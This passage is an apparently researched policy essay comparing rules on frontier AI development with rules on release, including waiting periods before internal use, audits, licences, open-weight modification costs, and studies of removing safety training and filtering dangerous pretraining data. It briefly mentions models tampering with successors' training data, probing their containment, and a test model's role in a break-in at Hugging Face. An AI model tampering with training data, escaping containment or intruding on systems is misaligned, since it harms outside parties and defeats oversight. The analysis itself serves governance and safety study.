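Brinton concludes from the gap that laboratories should be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal AI research. A company could still train a stronger model and withhold it, but could not use it to build the next one. Brinton thinks this rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but he favours it because it is clear, would not ruin the laboratories' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

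*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself among its five principles for legislation. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has voluntarily adopted a related rule, a short waiting period.

| Proposal | Condition before a new model may help to build its successor | Must the public have the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary experiment | 14 days after the end of training | No |
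| Amodei's suggestion for a law, as Patel describes it | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, possibly much longer later | No |
| Brinton | Public release | Yes |
| Patel | 90 days of public use | Yes |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate and wants the race to stop altogether. A waiting period without release also leaves the public at least as far behind as before, because the company can spend the time on other internal work. Patel's version is meant to make the company spend that time learning from public use.

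Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. If the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June counted as the release of that generation of models, Brinton's rule would have kept Mythos out of the company's AI research for 15 weeks. Patel's rule would have kept it out until at least early September.

The main argument for tying research to release is that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. Patel argues that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model with research. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a customer make a weapon, they are unlikely to catch one tampering with the next model's training data. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

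The problems that make a model dangerous to release only partly overlap with those that make it dangerous inside the laboratory. A perfectly obedient model would be dangerous in public because some people would ask it for weapons. It would be much less dangerous among a few hundred vetted researchers whose every request the company logs, so it could fail the test for release for a reason that has little to do with research. A model can also be acceptable in public but dangerous in the laboratory, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it ran without its commercial filters in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

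That second problem weakens the proposal because companies often use different versions internally from the ones they release. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable had been public for long enough, though Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards. Months of public use would reveal a good deal about the underlying model, but less about how it behaves without those safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported two researchers' view that laboratories have often not put internal safeguards in place. Requiring the same safeguards on internal and public versions would deal with this, but would make some safety tests impossible.

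Patel's answer to the worry about competitors is that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so rivals would get less help from it. But the public would then be unable to see the ability that makes the model most important, and independent researchers could not measure how much the model speeds up that research.

Research use would also be hard to define. A company could presumably use a model to fix its payroll software but not its training software, yet the same coding agent may do both in an afternoon. Developers also use unfinished models to produce or grade training data, sometimes for a later version of the same model. Brinton's rule might forbid this if read strictly, and then few companies could finish a modern model, but a loose reading would let a company treat most of its research as the completion of the current model. Inspectors would need to be inside the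 company to tell the difference, much as METR's staff were for eleven weeks. Amodei's principles include permanent evaluators of this kind, and without such evaluators the rule would depend largely on the company's word.

Perhaps the most serious risk is that the rule would push companies to release models too early. A laboratory that needs its newest model for research but cannot use it until release has a strong reason to rush safety work or play down a bad test result. A government could guard against that by reviewing models before release, but the reviewer would then control research as well. The Fable directive of 12 June 2026 was issued because of a disputed jailbreak in a commercial product. If Brinton's rule had been in force then, and a suspended model no longer counted as released, the directive would have stopped Anthropic from using the model to develop its successor.

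## The argument for regulating development itself

Duties to protect weights, contain models during tests and report escapes reach only a little way into the laboratory. Some people want governments to go much further, and their case rests on three claims:

1. Some serious dangers arise while a company is still developing a model.
2. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and officials can find them because the training takes so much computing power.
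3. Controls that begin at release come too late to deal with those dangers.

Proponents conclude from this that governments should regulate development directly. This conclusion is imprecise because a registration requirement and an outright ban both count as regulating development, and an objection that rules out a ban may not apply to a registration requirement.

### Dangers that arise before release

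The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can harm an outside company. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways its existing tests had missed. OpenAI says it paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access.

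This supports the claim about early dangers, but it also shows that a strict rule could leave problems undiscovered. People found the failures by using the model. If a law had barred staff from using it until it passed OpenAI's tests at the time, those tests would not have revealed the problem. A rule that let a few people use the model under close supervision would have kept most of the benefit.

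*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, adds that researchers may deliberately build a dangerous model to study it, much as some virologists make viruses more infectious. The developer would never release such a model, but someone could still steal it. The essay also points out, correctly, that some dangerous abilities appear only after release, when users fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. This is a poor argument for acting earlier, because a control on development would miss those abilities too.

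Other dangers don't come from any single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a laboratory fails to guard a powerful training method, and a foreign government steals it and uses it to build its own models. In the second, a developer has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on hazardous biological data. Testing each model alone might reveal little, but the two together could pose a serious risk.

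### Finding the laboratories

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Officials can draw up a list that short without special powers, and data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide.

A regulator can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments, so the regulator needs the company's records or someone inside the building to know when a particular training run starts.

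Counting the operations in a run is also harder than it sounds. Developers restart failed runs from an earlier checkpoint, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that work should count. Suppose two states each regulate models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a company's records look like this:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that produced the final weights | 8 × 10²⁵ |
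| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Part of the run that failed and had to start again | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| An older model writing training data | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Two states with the same threshold in their statutes can treat this model differently. A state that counts only the first two rows gets 9.5 × 10²⁵ and does not regulate the model, while a state that counts every row gets 1.25 × 10²⁶ and does.

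Better algorithms are a more basic problem for rules based on training compute. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Both models also did better when given more compute to reason with during use, which training compute doesn't include. If AI systems find more efficient ways to train their successors, training compute will become an even worse guide to what a model can do.

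The claim about concentration is therefore better supported than the claim about detection, because officials can identify the companies but cannot reliably tell from a training run's size whether it is dangerous.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to a company as a whole. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A covered company would have duties about how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models, and about matters such as vetting staff.

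Unlike the revenue thresholds in the American state laws, a spending threshold would cover a laboratory that sells nothing. A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that any attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

Their approach also avoids having to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or offering to others. These reports would cover its latest version whether the company called it a new model or an update, and whether or not it had been released.

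However, the proposal would also require an additional report between the scheduled ones when a company makes a "major decision" likely to bring a large gain in capability. Someone has to decide what counts as major, which brings back some of the difficulty that SB 53 has with the word "extensively".

The bigger weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below any spending threshold. They think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, but say they have no very good answer for smaller developers.

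### When a control comes too late

Outside testers often get very little time with a model before its launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures. Britain's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before Anthropic launched it in September 2025, tested Opus 4.5 for eight days that November, and had three working days with Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

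These figures are a good argument for longer tests, but a release law could require those. It could mandate sixty days of outside testing before any API opens without regulating the training run. Regulating development is justified only if testing comes too late in a way that more time before release cannot fix.

A control at release comes too late for harms that happen before release. One is theft, since testing a model cannot recover a stolen copy. Another is damage that a model does during its own training. A model's influence on its successors may be a third. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that it is, and the argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research. For fraud or fake images, a control at release is usually early enough.

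#### Rivals abroad

Defenders of development rules tend to overlook that release rules can reach more foreign companies. A government can apply a release law to any foreign company that wants customers there, as the European Union does, but it can regulate training only where it has jurisdiction over the laboratory or its computers. If the United States slowed its own laboratories, for example, Chinese ones could continue.

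*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, answers that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This is plausible for a rival that depends on copying but less convincing for one that does original research. The argument also gets weaker the longer a slowdown lasts.

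Amodei accepts part of the objection. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he still wants to slow the pace. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company that delays alone gives its competitors an advantage, which a national law would remove for domestic competitors but not for foreign ones.

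The objection applies to rules that slow training but hardly at all to security rules. Requiring developers to guard model weights properly makes it harder for a foreign rival to steal them.

### Five kinds of control

The instruments below start with the one that interferes least in a laboratory's work.

| Instrument | What it attaches to | Does it also decide what can be released? |
|---|---|---|
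| Registration and disclosure | A company or a planned training run | No |
| Audits | A company's controls and procedures | Only if the law makes a good audit a condition of release |
| Waiting period before internal use | Each new version of a capable model | Not directly |
| Licence to train | A training run or a laboratory | Yes, whenever officials refuse the licence |
| Ban on a kind of development | A method or a type of system | Yes, for everything it covers |

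#### Registration and disclosure

New York's register of large developers is an example already in law. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Rules like these leave every decision about training and release to the company.

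A company that has to report only after it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a serious risk, because governments and the public depend on the companies for most of what they know about frontier models. Requiring a report every quarter, whatever the company has found, reduces that incentive but does not eliminate it.

#### Audits and the White House accord

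On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred name for AI.

The two-page document sets out four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An outside auditor should then assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems reported.

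The accord covers training and deployment together, so an auditor never has to decide where one ends and the other begins. The accord also leaves release entirely to the company, which can launch its model in April even if the auditor reports in March that the monitoring does not work.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) described its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In early December, though, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December,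 with control standards and board reviews due in January.

#### SB 1047

California nearly made similar controls legally binding, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

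The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Annual outside audits would have followed. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, and the attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to do so led to such harm.

The bill would have restricted what a company could release, though without requiring a permit. It would have barred a developer from offering a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same clause would have barred the developer from using such a model itself, except for training, evaluation and compliance.

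Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The release of o1-mini that same month gave his objection some support.

#### Waiting periods

Requiring a wait before internal use goes further, because it restricts when a laboratory may use its own work. On 11 November, annawang (2026) proposed one version in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would first send an auditor a hash of the new weights, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if even one weight changes. The auditor could then identify the model later without holding a copy. For a fixed number of days after sending the hash, staff could use the model only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those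 involving many agents or very long tasks, take longer to find.

The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for instance to counter a harmful model already in circulation.

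Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking it too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing. The rule therefore delays a laboratory's use of new versions without stopping it. If a laboratory files a new version every Monday and the wait is ten days, then after the first wait the newest version its staff can use is always between 10 and 17 days old.

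Making developers wait before using a new model for AI research may slow overall progress only modestly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped that slowing down might add a year or two before AI reached critical abilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his later proposal for a waiting period in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because the simulated researchers continue with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures depend on one forecasting model, and they don't measure the wait's other benefit, that testers can examine a model before it starts to influence its successors. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer lag, under which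 only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

annawang's wording restricts internal use and says nothing about customers. Read literally, it would let a company open an API on the day it filed the hash, so that the public had a model the company's own programmers could not use. Few companies would want to do this, but a legislator who copied the rule would have to decide whether to allow it.

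#### Licences and rationing

The strictest regime that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, which they do not recommend, resembles nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. If officials refuse a licence to train a model, they also prevent its release. But a model trained under licence may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone forecast, and the government would then need a separate power over its release.

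The training runs that should need a licence are hard to define. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. The Center for American Progress describes the federal government's voluntary reviews as covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That definition stays current as models improve and works for a finished model, but an official who has to decide before training has no model to compare with existing ones.

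A government could also ration computing power. In one option from Lifland and colleagues, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 left for everything else, including training better models. Outside auditors with extensive access would check that the company kept to these shares.

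This rule about development pushes companies towards release, because a laboratory can comply only if it has customers. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, could not meet the 70% requirement without first putting something on sale. The trading firm that trains models for itself would have the same problem.

#### Bans

CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and suggests agents that plan over long periods as one candidate. Lifland and colleagues propose a temporary halt, during which companies stop improving their models altogether and use all their computing power to serve customers.

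A permanent ban has to specify which abilities or development methods it forbids. If it forbids an ability, a company may not find out that it has broken the law until it tests the model, which gives it another reason not to test. If it forbids a method, researchers may reach the same ability by a different one. A temporary halt to all improvement avoids these problems because nobody has to identify the dangerous projects, but it also stops the harmless ones. Either kind of ban prevents the release of models it stops from being built, but older and foreign models stay on the market.

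### Two levels in company policies

Some companies have set different danger thresholds for restricting release and restricting development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each kind of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

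OpenAI defined a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI was describing a future model, but a year later Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview described a model fairly close to this.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 followed a similar pattern. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, the company would not release it and would limit access to a core research team while it worked to reduce the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development.

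These policies treat release and development as separate points of control, but the lower level depends on work in the laboratory, because a company must test a model to know whether it has reached that level. The policies also let a research team keep working with a model too dangerous to release to the public, which does little about danger from the model's own conduct. And each company can rewrite its policy at any time.

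### Dividing the work between Washington and the states

The distinction between regulating development and regulating release would matter more if it determined which government could make the rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises a White House proposal to override state AI laws in favour of federal standards without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the text in July.

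A federal law that overrides state rules has to specify which ones. Congress could reserve rules on AI development for the federal government and leave rules on its use to the states. A state could then punish someone who used AI to commit fraud, but only the federal government could tell a laboratory how to train its models.

Dividing AI rules into those on development and those on use leaves it unclear where parts of California's SB 53 belong. Its requirement to protect unreleased weights looks like a rule on development. The quarterly summaries it requires concern companies' internal use of models, but much of that use consists of developing the next model. The report a company must publish when it first offers a model to outsiders concerns release, which the division doesn't mention. A court would have to assign each provision to one category or the other, and companies would have good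 reason to argue that the provisions they disliked were rules on development.

State rules on use could also affect training. If a state made developers pay whenever a customer used a model for fraud, a company might retrain the model to refuse a whole class of requests, and it would probably not keep a separate version for the other 49 states. Congress would then have to decide whether such a rule still counts as regulating only use.

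Mistakes about the boundary would also do more harm than they do within a single statute. If a company misjudges when it has deployed a model under SB 53, the public gets a report late. If Congress barred the states from regulating development and passed no rules of its own, development would go unregulated.

### Drug trials

Other fields already have separate rules for developing a product and selling it. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Selling the drug requires a separate approval, which usually comes years later, if at all.

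In drug regulation, permission to test a drug on people and approval to sell it are legally distinct but closely connected, because the trials produce the evidence for approval. Regulation of development also begins later than the term suggests. A chemist can make a new molecule without asking the regulator, which gets involved when people are about to take it. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that point might be when a developer first lets a model act on real computer systems.

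Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, so a regulator can write rules for each product. A drug company also does not usually make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory, whereas an AI company can change its model overnight.

The comparison with drug regulation fails in two further ways. People in a drug trial agree to the risk, whereas Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running a test. And a drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it cannot sell, so refusing approval usually ends the project. An AI company that cannot sell a model can still use it to write software and train its successor. Control over sales would therefore give AI regulators much less power over development than it gives drug regulators.

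### Modified organisms

European law on genetically modified organisms is a closer model for a separate law on AI development. One directive governs the contained use of modified micro-organisms, mostly in laboratories and factories, and another governs the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment, including field trials and sale.

An activity counts as contained use if the user takes specific measures to limit a modified organism's contact with people and the environment. Intentionally introducing the organism into the environment without such measures is a deliberate release. Whether the organism has left the company does not affect the classification, and supplying a modified microbe to another laboratory for contained use does not count as placing it on the market. A similar definition for AI would avoid many of the arguments about third parties and early customers,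 because a partner's work in a sealed environment would count as contained use, while a company's own staff running an agent on the open internet would not.

The rules for contained use become stricter as the danger increases. For work in the lowest of four risk classes, a laboratory notifies the authorities when it first uses the premises and can then continue without further notice. For work in the two highest classes, it needs consent before it starts. The laboratory must immediately report any accident, defined as a significant and unintended release that could endanger people or the environment. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured, whereas California requires a company to report stolen model weights only if someone has been.

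Containment is harder to apply to AI than to modified bacteria, partly because a company wants its model to do useful work while it is still contained. Bacteria can make insulin in a sealed tank, and the factory purifies the insulin before shipping it. Code written by an internal model goes into products and other models, and nobody has an equally reliable way to remove anything harmful from it. Unlike bacteria, a model may also look for flaws in its containment.

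Risk classes are also harder to assign to AI models than to biology experiments. A biologist can usually judge the danger of an experiment beforehand from what is known about the parent organism and the inserted gene. An AI regulator who classified GLM-5.3 by its predecessor would have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

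## What others can develop from published weights

Europe's rules on contained use work because somebody runs the laboratory and can control access to it. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can control who has them, and anyone with a copy can continue developing the model. Their results depend on their money, data and skill. Some changes cost a few dollars or less, while others take several times more computing power than the original developer used.

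### What each kind of modification costs

A downstream developer is anyone who modifies a model that another organisation made. The smallest training job is usually fine-tuning on examples of one task, such as writing a hospital's discharge letters. Continued pretraining trains the model on much more text, perhaps to teach it a new language. A developer can also run reinforcement learning on many thousands of tasks, or leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to tools.

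The estimates below illustrate the costs, using the K2 Team's largest model as an example. They apply the usual rule of thumb for training compute and assume a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Work on the model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | $90 |
| Continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²³ | 98,000 | $300,000 |
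| The original pretraining, for comparison | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Further training with 5.7 times the original compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 million | $25 million |

The last row uses the same proportion of extra training as a commercial product described below. The costs leave out staff, data and failed runs. A model this large does not fit on one chip, so even the $90 job needs several servers for a short time.

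Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a thin layer on top of them. That is enough for the hospital, whose model already writes well and only needs to follow its format.

Safeguards are easy to weaken because developers add many of them through fine-tuning, which leaves the knowledge they are meant to block in the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing time. That result is old, and the largest models now cost more to modify. But anyone who modifies a model can share the new weights, so later users don't have to pay for the modification.

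Fine-tuning can also compromise the safeguards of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. But a company hosting such a service can inspect the training data and delete the modified model. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

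Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode them, so a bank that trains a model on its customer letters might make it less cautious without noticing. Weakened safeguards give people access to abilities the model already has, rather than adding new ones, so they matter little for a weak model but a great deal for a strong one.

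Adding tools to a model requires no training, and the main expense is running the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal group could afford that, and no provider could watch for suspicious requests.

A model's size gives some protection. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Dell's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face lists it for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. But people can rent such servers, and according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*,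 Moonshot made the model easier to run by publishing parts of its infrastructure along with the weights.

### A leading product built on another company's weights

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Its launch post did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor confirmed the connection after a developer noticed an identifier in its API responses that referred to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, so Cursor had added about three times as much compute as Moonshot had spent.

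Moonshot was pleased and wrote, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor had done both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. It added that Cursor used the model under a commercial agreement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models and rents out training infrastructure. Cursor therefore did not need its own cluster for this part of the work.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that during reinforcement learning, the model attempts each coding problem several times in a close copy of a real Cursor session. The problems reflect what Cursor's customers most often ask for, and later stages include more hard ones. The model also learns to summarise its progress so that it can continue working on tasks too long for its context window.

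Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and put 85% of the compute into its own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That is about 5.7 times the compute used for the base model. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs in several programming languages, and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a far lower cost per task.

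Cursor's case is strong evidence that a downstream developer can reach the frontier in one field. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary user of published weights could do, because Cursor had a large budget, specialised staff and a product from which it could learn which tasks to train on. It also does not show that Cursor could have caught up in fields it did not train for.

Cursor has moved away from building on other developers' weights. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the tool Grok Build. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor wrote that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. Kimi K2.5 may have been limiting Cursor technically, but the company also faced political pressure. Faisal (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor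 told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

A hostile developer could use similar methods to make a model more dangerous. OpenAI tested this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical experts, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

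The refusals were easy to remove. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability.

For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and answer expert questions. On a test requiring long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human expert baseline. The modified model still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. It scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

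The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on a separate set of professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also had the model choose among several possible next steps and trained it on another model's successful attempts, but these methods added at most four percentage points.

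The model usually failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Web access barely helped. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and what it found helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the High level in either field, even when trained with the company's own technology. This finding contributed to the decision to publish. The study is useful because it tested what a well-funded attacker could make of the model, whereas developers had usually tested only the version they were about to publish. But the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

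The cybersecurity result also depends on how good models were in 2025. Developers have since used post-training to make models much better at hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Weights from the same pretraining run were already public, so an outsider with Z.ai's data, skill and budget might have made a similar gain. It is no longer safe to assume that further training adds little to an attacker's abilities.

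Wallace and colleagues raise another problem with judging each release by how much it adds. Suppose five companies publish models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best public model before it. Each company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the highest score among public models by 15 points.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

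If fine-tuning cannot reliably hide dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep it out of the weights during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, by a team from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without a filter that removed text related to biological threats.

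The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small classifier chose which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but scored no better than chance on one version of the biology test.

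The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this training, which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

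However, each of these attacks cost only about $100 (about 17 hours on two chips, at $3 per chip-hour) and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed that filtering can stop someone with a small budget, but not whether it would stop someone with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information it receives later. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. A model with a search engine could therefore make up for some of what it never learned, although a person could use the same search engine without the model. A post-training safeguard helped against supplied passages, but every defence failed when the team combined those passages with fine-tuning. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what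 a person would need to make a weapon.

How thoroughly a developer filters training data probably matters a great deal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data was not cut this way, and found little difference in biology. Half of a large dataset may still contain most of the important facts. The *Deep Ignorance* filter, by contrast, was designed to err on the side of removing too much.

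Later work has tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To make a model with 1 billion weights predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

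A factor of 20 may still not be enough to stop a determined group. If undoing filtering alone took a billion tokens in a model like the K2 Team's, undoing the stronger version would take 20 billion. Under the assumptions in the table above, that would raise the cost from about $300 to $6,000, which would deter a curious student but not a government.

Filtering a model's training data may reduce unwanted abilities more in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Whether it also applies to models that work with proteins or genomes was still an open question. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on such genomes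 and improved some of its abilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Nobody knows how much better an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been at these tasks.

A developer that filters its training data can still restore the missing knowledge later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this would be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. A company could therefore publish a filtered model and offer trusted customers a complete version without training both from scratch. But it would have to plan this before or during pretraining, possibly a year before anyone outside the company saw either version.

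### Kimi K3.1 Pro

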